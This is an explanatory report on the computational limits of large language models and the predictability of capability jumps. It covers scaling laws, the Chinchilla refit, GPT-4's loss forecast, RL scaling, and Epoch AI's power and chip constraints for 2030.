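# Computational limits of AI systems and the predictability of capability jumps

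## What counts as a limit and what counts as a prediction

A computational limit on an AI system is a bound on what that system can work out. The bound may come from mathematics, the system's design, or the supply of machines to run it on. A capability jump is a result well above the trend set by earlier systems, measured by how many months or years of progress it represents at the earlier rate. People who plan around AI want to know how far present methods can go and how much warning there will be before the next large change, and experts disagree on both. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because "limit" and "predict" each cover several separate claims. Two people can therefore read the same chart correctly and draw opposite conclusions.

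### How a language model works

This report is mostly about large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. English tokens mostly coincide with words, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title in *Speech and Language Processing*. The model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of multiplications and additions whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Most leading models use the transformer, a network design from 2017 that can use earlier tokens when processing each token.

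Training begins with pretraining. Developers run a very large body of text through the model, much of it from the web, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The model learns a fair amount of grammar and arithmetic this way because they help it predict the next token, although no one enters the rules. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which continues text and does little else dependably. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied with another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old.

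Developers train the base model further to make it useful. They show it tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses. Then they have people or other models choose the better of two answers, and train the model toward the chosen one. Finally, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math problems, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model receives a reward for good answers or completed tasks.

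Inference means running a trained model. The model produces a token, adds it to the text, and processes the longer text to produce the next one, until it produces a token that marks the end. Its parameters don't change. The computation this takes, called inference compute, depends on how much text the model generates. Current models generate a lot because they produce a chain of thought before answering, which is intermediate text that they then process along with the prompt. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains in 2025 came increasingly from later training stages and inference compute, and less than before from model size. This makes gains harder to predict, because the best-known forecasting formulas describe only pretraining.

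### Counting the computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For pretraining, a simple rule gives it to a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the 6 operations per parameter per token in training from matrix multiplication. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. This involves two calculations per layer, each as large as the forward one. One gives the correction to the layer's own parameters, and the other gives the values used to calculate corrections in the layer below. Together they add 4 operations. Inference has no backward pass,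 so it takes about 2 operations per parameter per token.

Llama 3.1 405B trained on over 15 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The same formula gives 5.5 × 10²³ for an older model, LLaMA-65B, which matches the figure in the research group Epoch AI's database. This is weak confirmation, since Epoch AI prefers to use this formula whenever it has the parameter and token counts.

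Developers often keep parameter and token counts secret. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how to estimate training compute without them, by multiplying the chips' time in use by their peak speed and by the share of that speed that real training runs reach, typically 30 to 50 per cent. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, 2,500 chip-days at 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and 30 per cent utilisation come to 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. When parameter counts are available, the calculation includes only the active parameters for models known as mixtures of experts, which use only part of their network for any one token. Epoch AI gives its most secure estimates a margin of a factor of 3 in either direction and its most speculative ones, including GPT-4's, a factor of about 31. Charts that plot ability against compute have the same uncertainty on their horizontal axis. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, in February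 2025, was the first model in its data to pass 10²⁶ operations.

### Loss and perplexity

The standard measure of how well a model predicts text is its loss, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) calculates it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. For example, if a model gave the three tokens in a piece of unfamiliar text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its loss on that text would be about 0.77.

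- −ln 0.5 = 0.693
- −ln 0.25 = 1.386
- −ln 0.8 = 0.223

The sum is 2.303, and the loss is the average, 0.768. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^0.768, or about 2.15. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Confident mistakes raise the loss the most. A correct token to which the model gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum, twice as much as the three tokens above combined.

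In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should adopt this number as a common yardstick of progress, and he published OpenAI's own values as a start. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi (2026), welcomed the proposal in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but pointed out that loss is hard to compare between companies, because they use different data and split text into tokens differently. For example, if another model treated the three tokens as one and gave it a probability of 0.1, which is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, it would have predicted the text equally well, but its loss would be 2.303 instead of 0.768. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this distortion, but not the one caused by choosing different texts.

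### Kinds of limit

Some limits apply to every computer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Other problems can be solved in principle but take too long to solve as they grow. For example, perfect play in a version of chess on an n-by-n board takes time that rises faster than any fixed power of n. More training or hardware can't change these results. But they are statements about all cases, so a system can fail on some contrived inputs and still handle nearly every one that people care about. Programmers often show that a particular program stops, for instance. Such theorems therefore seldom set a level of performance beyond which AI can't progress.

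Architectural limits are narrower. A transformer uses a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it produces. For Llama 3.1 405B, this is about 8 × 10¹¹ operations, however hard the problem is. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the network's layers can perform, a single pass will not solve it in general. But if the same model first writes ten thousand tokens of working, it can use roughly ten thousand times as much arithmetic, and each pass can build on what earlier passes wrote. A proof about transformers that must answer immediately may therefore not apply to transformers that use a chain of thought or call a calculator, and engineers can also change the architecture.

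Other limits come from resources, meaning what the world can supply and someone will pay for. The Llama run used 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. On chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that peak, it would take about a million chip-days, or 10,000 chips for 105 days. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text, needs a hundred times the compute, so finishing in the same 105 days would take a million chips and the electricity to run them. At the start of 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* already put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A resource limit holds only for a given time and budget. It rises when chips become cheaper or when a better training method reaches the same loss with less compute, and it may stop one company but not a richer competitor.

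A failure alone does not show which of these limits caused it, or whether any did. When a model multiplies long numbers incorrectly, its network may have too few layers. It may also have had no room to write out its working, or have been trained on too few examples, and in those cases the failure is little help in predicting what the next model will do.

### What there is to predict

Forecasts differ just as much in what they predict. The most modest predict a model's loss. Researchers fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the losses of smaller models, then use it to estimate a larger model's loss from its planned size and data before the expensive training run begins. More ambitious forecasts predict a downstream score, which is a model's result on a known test such as MMLU, a set of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. The most ambitious predict the scale or the date at which a specific ability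 will appear, such as finding and exploiting a serious software flaw without help. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats what a model of a given scale will be able to do as a scientific question, and the scale companies will train at next year as a partly economic one. A forecast of a date depends on answering both questions correctly.

Being able to forecast loss does not mean we can forecast the rest, partly because loss is an average. A second model that gave each of the three tokens in the earlier example a probability of 0.464 would also have a loss of 0.768. But if the last token is the answer to a question, and both models pick tokens according to their probabilities, the original model would answer correctly 80 per cent of the time and the second about 46 per cent of the time.

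Over large bodies of text such differences may even out. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) build on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if their pretraining data is the same, even when their architectures differ. They add that those capabilities can still be hard to know in advance. Both statements can be true because a researcher can infer a model's capabilities from another model with the same data and loss, but only if a model has already reached that loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, made a similar complaint about OpenAI's published values. In a passage reproduced by thezvi, he wrote that nobody had "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis." He offered no survey of forecasts to support such a broad claim, but a loss forecast does leave out which abilities a model will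 have at a given loss.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that average scores over many tasks follow smooth curves as models grow, while scores on single tasks may improve steadily, level off or get worse. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task scores closely fitted a linear scaling law in 39 per cent of cases. A task that departs from a straight line can still follow some other regular curve, but a forecaster who assumed a linear law would have been wrong in most cases.

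Loss also doesn't capture what happens after pretraining. RL and a longer chain of thought can raise a model's scores without changing the loss of its base model. CSET also observes that nobody can predict capabilities that nobody thought to measure, a problem that better curve-fitting does not solve.

### The main views

The positions in this debate mostly answer different questions. One group holds that loss falls predictably with compute, along a curve that researchers can extrapolate, and bolder versions extend this claim to test scores. Another group argues that power, chips, data and money set the ceiling, which concerns how large a model anyone will be able to train, and by when. Theorists who prove limits on transformers address what the architecture can compute, usually without regard to cost or date. Some researchers take current models' failures on particular tests as a sign that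 a ceiling has already arrived, but this claim is about existing systems and leaves open what kind of limit they have met. There is also a dispute over whether scores and specific abilities can be predicted. One side believes that new abilities emerge suddenly at some scale, and critics reply that the choice of measure creates the jump. Both sides can accept that loss falls smoothly.

Several of these views can therefore be true together. Loss might stay on the same curve as compute increases another hundredfold, and an ability that no one had thought to test for might still appear partway through that increase.

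## The view that scaling follows laws that can be extrapolated

The case for predictability starts from a pattern found in many kinds of neural network. Each time the scale of training grows by a given factor, the loss falls by a roughly constant proportion, a relation called a power law. If y = x^−0.5, for example, multiplying x by four halves y, whatever the starting value of x. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, so researchers can extend it from small models to larger ones.

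People who say that scaling works often mean more than that loss falls predictably with compute. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak hypothesis, that error falls as a power of compute, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. A loss curve that went flat would refute the weak hypothesis. They argue that no particular result would refute the strong one, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or at what scale. They also call the weak hypothesis uninteresting on its own, since most people care about loss only as a sign of ability. This slightly understates its value because, as they note, developers use it to choose a design from small runs, and the full-scale run is usually too expensive to repeat.

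### The first laws for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found a power law for each resource, which held as long as the other resources were plentiful:

- loss ∝ N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- loss ∝ D^−0.095, where D is the number of training tokens
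- loss ∝ C^−0.050, where C is training compute, divided in the best way between N and D

In Kaplan and colleagues' results, doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5 per cent, and using a hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21 per cent. The trends spanned more than six orders of magnitude and showed no bend at the upper end. Varying the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss, so a forecaster could ignore most engineering details and look only at scale.

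If extended far enough, these formulas give a loss near zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve would have to flatten eventually but had no data showing where.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Companies largely followed this advice. By early 2022 the largest models had grown from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to 530 billion, but nearly all of them had still trained on about 300 billion tokens.

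### The Chinchilla formula

Kaplan and colleagues' advice was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. The results differed partly because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and which developers lower as a run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning rate schedule for every run. The loss partway through a long schedule is higher than the loss of a run planned to stop at that point, which distorted their comparison between short and long training. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

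Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their conclusion on a large model. The existing model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same amount of compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and its MMLU score of 67.5 per cent was more than 7 points higher.

Their formula for the loss has three parts:

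L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that a perfect predictor of the text would still have. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for having trained on only D tokens. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla itself they give:

- parameter penalty: 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 = 0.083
- data penalty: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 0.163
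- loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

A run with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between model size and data, has ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. The parameter penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or 2.2, to 0.038, and the data penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.28, or 1.9, to 0.086. Adding these to the irreducible loss of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.81. Such a run was hypothetical in 2022, but Llama 3.1 405B has since used about 60 times Chinchilla's compute.

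### The refit

Two years later it emerged that the published coefficients were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart. Each dot on the chart stood for a training run, and its colour encoded the loss. From 240 of these dots they fitted the same formula again and got:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

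Two mistakes caused the discrepancy. The paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values because the researchers had averaged the errors instead of adding them, as they later confirmed. The early stop also explained why their margins of error were so narrow, since margins that tight would have required some 600,000 training runs.

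The table applies both versions to the same runs, using the rounded coefficients for the original.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original fit | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 100 times Chinchilla's compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.85 |
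| Unlimited scale | – | – | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two fits use the same formula and draw on the same set of experiments, and their predictions for the two models that exist differ by less than 0.04. The predictions diverge at larger scales. The original coefficients give a loss of 1.814 for the hundredfold run, which is slightly below the refitted floor of 1.8172. A rich company could therefore reach this loss under the original fit, but no amount of scale would be enough under the refitted one.

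The form of the law survived, since the refit matched the data better than the original did. The refit also resolved an inconsistency in the original results. The original coefficients implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20, and their two other methods had also given about 20. The refit gives about 20 as well. Still, the episode shows that a formula can fit existing runs closely and leave predictions for much larger runs poorly determined.

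### Diminishing returns and the constant E

Subtracting E from the loss leaves the part that scale can remove. With the original coefficients, this reducible loss is 0.247 for Chinchilla, 0.124 at a hundred times the compute and 0.062 at ten thousand times. Each hundredfold increase in compute halves it. The first halving takes an additional 99 times Chinchilla's compute, and the second takes another 9,900 times. Returns diminish steeply but predictably, and the formula contains no point at which further scale stops helping.

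The decline in loss looks steeper if one subtracts the floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys published exponents, reports that nearly all studies that fit a pure power law, with no floor, find that the loss falls as about C^−0.05, while Chinchilla's reducible loss (the loss above the floor) falls as about C^−0.154. The two descriptions can look much alike within the range of the data, but they make incompatible predictions beyond it. Starting from Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, a pure power law with an exponent of 0.05 would bring the loss down to 1.54 at a hundred times the compute, which is below the floor in either version of the Chinchilla formula.

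Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, meaning the uncertainty that remains even for an ideal predictor. Suppose a story describes a coin toss, and the next word is either "heads" or "tails". An ideal predictor can only give each word a probability of 0.5, which results in a loss of 0.69 on that word. Further training can't lower this loss, so it doesn't reflect a lack of skill in the model.

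E is therefore a poor measure of how capable a model can become. A model whose loss had reached E would predict its training text as well as anything could, including any chess games or mathematical proofs in it, and no one knows what else such a model could do. Like any loss, E also depends on the text and the tokens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a floor of 1.9 for its own data. No experiment has observed E. It is the value at which a fitted curve would level off if extended forever, which is why correcting a fitting error could move it by 0.12. E does rule out any plan that relies on the loss of a given text continuing to fall by the same proportion indefinitely.

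### GPT-4's advance predictions

Forecasting a future training run is harder than fitting a curve to finished ones. The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor, L = aC^b + c, to the losses of small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using its partial results, the company predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training set. The prediction was very accurate.

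OpenAI also predicted a score that means more to users, GPT-4's pass rate on the programming problems in HumanEval. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the company extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate, again as a power law, and registered its predictions before training ended. It had sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The predictions worked well for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

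OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because its method needs every small model to solve a problem at least occasionally. A new ability would show on the problems that small models never solve, and the method cannot make forecasts for those. OpenAI also forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, which does not determine the average pass rate. If a model passes one problem 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time, its average pass rate is 50 per cent, but the average logarithm corresponds to a rate of 30 per cent.

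Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss, because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, training compute, data or method, and its charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. The GPT-4 Technical Report gives no advance prediction for the bar exam or the other human exams that made GPT-4 famous, and it says that some abilities remain hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, smaller models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Still, OpenAI made its prediction before an expensive training run and extrapolated across four orders of magnitude, which is strong evidence that loss follows a law when a developer keeps the method fixed.

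### Scaling laws for RL

RL needs its own scaling laws, and its share of compute has been growing. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used more than ten times as much RL compute as its predecessor o1. Until late 2025, developers had no accepted way to forecast how much such an increase would improve a model.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, held back 1,000 problems, and measured how often the model solved them as training went on. A pass rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

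pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In an invented example, the pass rate starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.60, C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours, and B is 1. The pass rate is then 0.40 at 2,000 GPU-hours, 0.47 at 4,000, 0.52 at 8,000 and 0.56 at 16,000, which leaves only about 0.04 to gain.

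In their main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the rest, up to 100,000. The actual results followed the prediction closely. The same was true for a larger model, for which they fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. These extrapolations, by a factor of two or three, can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but they are far shorter than OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast, which extrapolated by a factor of 10,000. The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, although the trend was consistent on a separate mathematics competition.

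The fitted ceiling applies to one model trained with one recipe, meaning the full set of choices about how to train, and an engineer can often raise it. In one comparison, calculating the network's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. But in the final recipe, which combined all the best choices, going back to low precision made little difference for the same model. Other choices, such as how to average the errors within a batch, mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller one's results with a sixth of the RL compute.

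Later work has made the ceiling look even less certain. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a simpler log-linear law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points and there is no ceiling. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps of two RL runs on a 14-billion-parameter model almost perfectly. When the team extended the runs to 350 steps, or nearly twice the compute, the run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the run that also included coding problems levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less reliable for coding and planning.

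They also suggest why the two laws are hard to tell apart. In their mathematical model, RL mainly changes how often a language model picks each of the solution strategies it already has, and both formulas approximate this process over a limited range. Either formula is off by less than 1 per cent when training moves the probability of choosing a valid strategy by up to 30 percentage points. A good fit early in a run is therefore very weak evidence that a ceiling exists, and even weaker evidence of where it is. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, similarly conclude that only a run long enough to level off can reliably identify its ceiling.

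Shen and colleagues studied how the results of RL depend on the pretraining before it. They used chess, where a computer can check every move and small models already play reasonably well. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used RL to train a selection of them on chess puzzles. The lower a model's loss after pretraining, the more puzzles it solved after RL. The rank correlation was 0.93 at low RL compute and 0.99 at high. Models that had seen more games also improved faster per tenfold increase in RL compute. The pattern held for a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. If it also holds for models hundreds of times larger, which nobody has shown, forecasters could use pretraining laws to help predict what RL can do with a given base model.

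Extrapolations reach further outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the raw scores of RL agents rise unevenly, but their Elo ratings, the kind used for chess players, rise log-linearly with compute and allow extrapolation across up to two orders of magnitude.

### Why loss might follow a power law

An extrapolation is safer when the curve's shape can be explained, and statistics explains part of it. Hoffmann and colleagues derived their three terms by separating the error of an ideal predictor from the errors due to limited size and limited training. For simple networks, theory suggests that the size penalty should shrink in proportion to 1/√N, and that the data penalty can shrink no faster than 1/√D. The fitted exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, are both below 0.5, so the theory explains the form of the equation better than its fitted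 values.

Gundlach and colleagues note that several theories attribute the scaling exponents to the data. In one, from Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, the data vary along d independent directions, and a model with N parameters divides that space into about N regions and learns an answer for each. Making every region half as wide takes 2^d times as many regions, so the error falls as a power of N, with an exponent that gets smaller as d grows. On this theory, language has a small exponent because text varies in so many ways.

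Eric Michaud and colleagues propose a different mechanism, the quantization model, in which a network learns separate skills, starting with the ones that help most often. If the skill in position k is useful with a frequency proportional to k^−1.34, then the error left after learning the first n skills is proportional to n^−0.34. This would match Chinchilla's parameter exponent if the number of skills learned grew in proportion to the number of parameters. The network could learn each skill abruptly while its overall loss, averaged over an enormous number of skills, fell smoothly.

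The number of directions in which real text varies and the frequency of each skill are both hard to measure. Developers can use either theory to explain a measured exponent, but not yet to predict the exponent at a scale no one has tried.

The exponent in a scaling law may also change. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a broken power law for neural networks in 2022, which looks like several straight lines joined by smooth bends on a logarithmic chart. A bend can greatly affect a forecast. If the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.3 up to some level of compute and 0.1 beyond it, a hundredfold increase in compute past the bend leaves 63 per cent of that loss, while extrapolating from the earlier trend would predict 25 per cent. Small training runs that stop short of the bend may show no sign of it.

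Real data do show some curvature. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the first, middle and last thirds of their best results gave different projections, and left the matter for future work. *Skaling* (2026) tests the Chinchilla formula on other sets of training runs. On one set, the formula fitted very well, with an R² of 0.995, but its error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The paper's proposed replacement roughly halved the error inside the range but barely reduced it far outside. More flexible formulas can follow more kinds of curve. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate extrapolations for an agent playing a video game and for a language model's error rate in a mathematics competition as its chain of thought gets longer. Both tests used results that other researchers had already published, so they are weaker evidence than a prediction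 registered in advance.

### When small runs rank recipes wrongly

All of these laws describe what happens when a developer scales up one training recipe. But developers keep changing the recipe, and they choose the changes by testing them on small runs. This works if an improvement that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one, which isn't true of some improvements.

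In an invented example, one recipe has a reducible loss of 0.40 at 10²⁰ operations and another has 0.44, so a developer comparing them at that scale would pick the first. But if the first improves with an exponent of 0.10 and the second with 0.15, the second overtakes it at about 7 × 10²⁰ operations. At 10²⁴ operations, the second has a reducible loss of 0.11 and the first 0.16.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls algorithms scale-dependent if they help little or even do harm at small scale but help more as compute grows. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a mixture of experts might save a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ operations and three quarters of it at 10²⁵.

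The best measurements come from Gundlach and colleagues, whom he cites. They compared transformers with the LSTM, the design that dominated language modelling before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimate the gap at about 77 times for the compute budgets of 2017. By contrast, most later refinements to the transformer gave about the same proportional saving at every scale they tested. Switching from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's, like switching from the LSTM to the transformer, gives a larger proportional saving at larger scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that it was equivalent to having 1.75 times as much compute for a model the size of GPT-2 and 4 times as much for one the size of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022.

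These findings are less secure than the loss curves. The largest transformer Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and their estimates for modern budgets extend the lines by many orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that better tuning might improve the LSTM's curve, and that several earlier studies found little difference in exponents between architectures. The exponents matter for the theories above because, if the data alone fixed them, changing the architecture would shift the line without changing its slope, and no two lines would cross.

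A careful developer can guard against wrong rankings by comparing slopes instead of single results. Khatri and colleagues did this for RL, where small batches and short chains of thought looked better early in training, but the fitted curves correctly showed that larger batches and longer chains would overtake them. The method needs several runs, or one fairly long run, for every idea, and a difference in slope as small as the one in the invented example could easily be lost in the noise. It also doesn't help when an idea looks so bad in its first small test that nobody runs a second.

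Some of what looks like steady progress in algorithms may come from growing compute, which makes forecasting harder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when a developer has enough compute to use them. A sudden leap in algorithms would then bring little benefit until compute caught up. Davidson thinks the distortion is small in practice. He guesses that companies compare each new model with the scaling curve of the previous one, which is only months older, and that compute does not grow enough in that time to inflate the estimate of algorithmic progress much. He asks companies to publish the figures that would settle the question, including how their newest algorithms perform at the previous year's scale.

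## The view that power, chips, data and money set the ceiling

The Chinchilla formula predicts the loss for a run with 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute, but it doesn't cover whether developers could get the electricity and chips. Such a run would take about 6 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly twelve times as many as the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶. According to the resource view, developers will run short of something they have to buy or build long before the loss curve goes flat. This view is easier to test than most others in the debate, because researchers can count power stations, chip factories and web pages, estimate the ceiling in advance, and check the estimate as the years pass.

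### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

The most detailed attempt is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). The training compute of the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year, and the largest runs then used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Six more years at that rate would bring the largest runs to 2 × 10²⁹. To check whether this was feasible, Epoch AI calculated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

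| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in operations | High estimate divided by low |
|---|---|---|
| Power, using several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 100 |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 50 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | about 3,300 |
| Latency (signal delays) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | about 33 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible, and that power would become the limit first, followed by chips. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. But the low estimates for power, chips and data are all below 2 × 10²⁹, so that figure is a best guess that could well be too high. Epoch AI also did not settle whether anyone would pay for the chips, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

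### Power and chips

The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by then, lower-precision arithmetic to double that, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

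US data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts. At 15 per cent growth a year they would reach 90 gigawatts by 2030, and ordinary computing would take 60 of those, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied company might hold a third of that and devote 80 per cent of its share to one training run, which comes to 8 gigawatts. The margin over 6 gigawatts is thin and depends heavily on the growth rate, since growth of 12 per cent a year would give only 5 gigawatts.

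No single American site is likely to supply more than 10 gigawatts by 2030, so the largest training runs may have to use data centres in several regions. This is workable because the sites only need to exchange results once per batch of training text. A company could also pay for new power stations. Epoch AI estimated that powering the chips this way would add about 40 per cent to their cost by 2030, and that developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years. Transmission lines take longer, at about ten years, and new power plants in the US were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection.

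The bottlenecks in chip supply were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the production of that high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI projected that chip production would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year. Its central estimate was that one company could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s for a single training run in 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need almost 20 million.

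### Why more chips cannot always make a run larger

The latency limit would remain even if chips and power were free. Training is partly sequential, so a run of fixed length has time for only a limited number of consecutive steps.

Developers feed text to the model in batches. The algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch, and the next batch can't start until that adjustment is done. A developer with more chips can process more tokens at once in a bigger batch. Beyond a certain point, known as the critical batch size, the extra tokens barely improve each adjustment. Epoch AI assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the size GPT-4 is rumoured to have used.

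The layers of the network also have to run in order, forward and then backward. Each layer needs four matrix multiplications in each direction. On the hardware Epoch AI considered, one multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and the chips that share it need another 9.2 microseconds to exchange results. The eight multiplications and exchanges for each layer therefore take about 110 microseconds. Dividing each multiplication among more chips doesn't remove this delay, and lengthens it once the chips are in different servers.

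Suppose a training run may last nine months, or about 24 million seconds, and each layer takes 120 microseconds per batch. A model with 700 trillion parameters would need 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or about 230 million batches. That leaves a tenth of a second per batch, enough to pass through some 850 layers. Epoch AI calculates that this is the largest model whose training could finish in time, and that training it would take 6 × 10³¹ operations.

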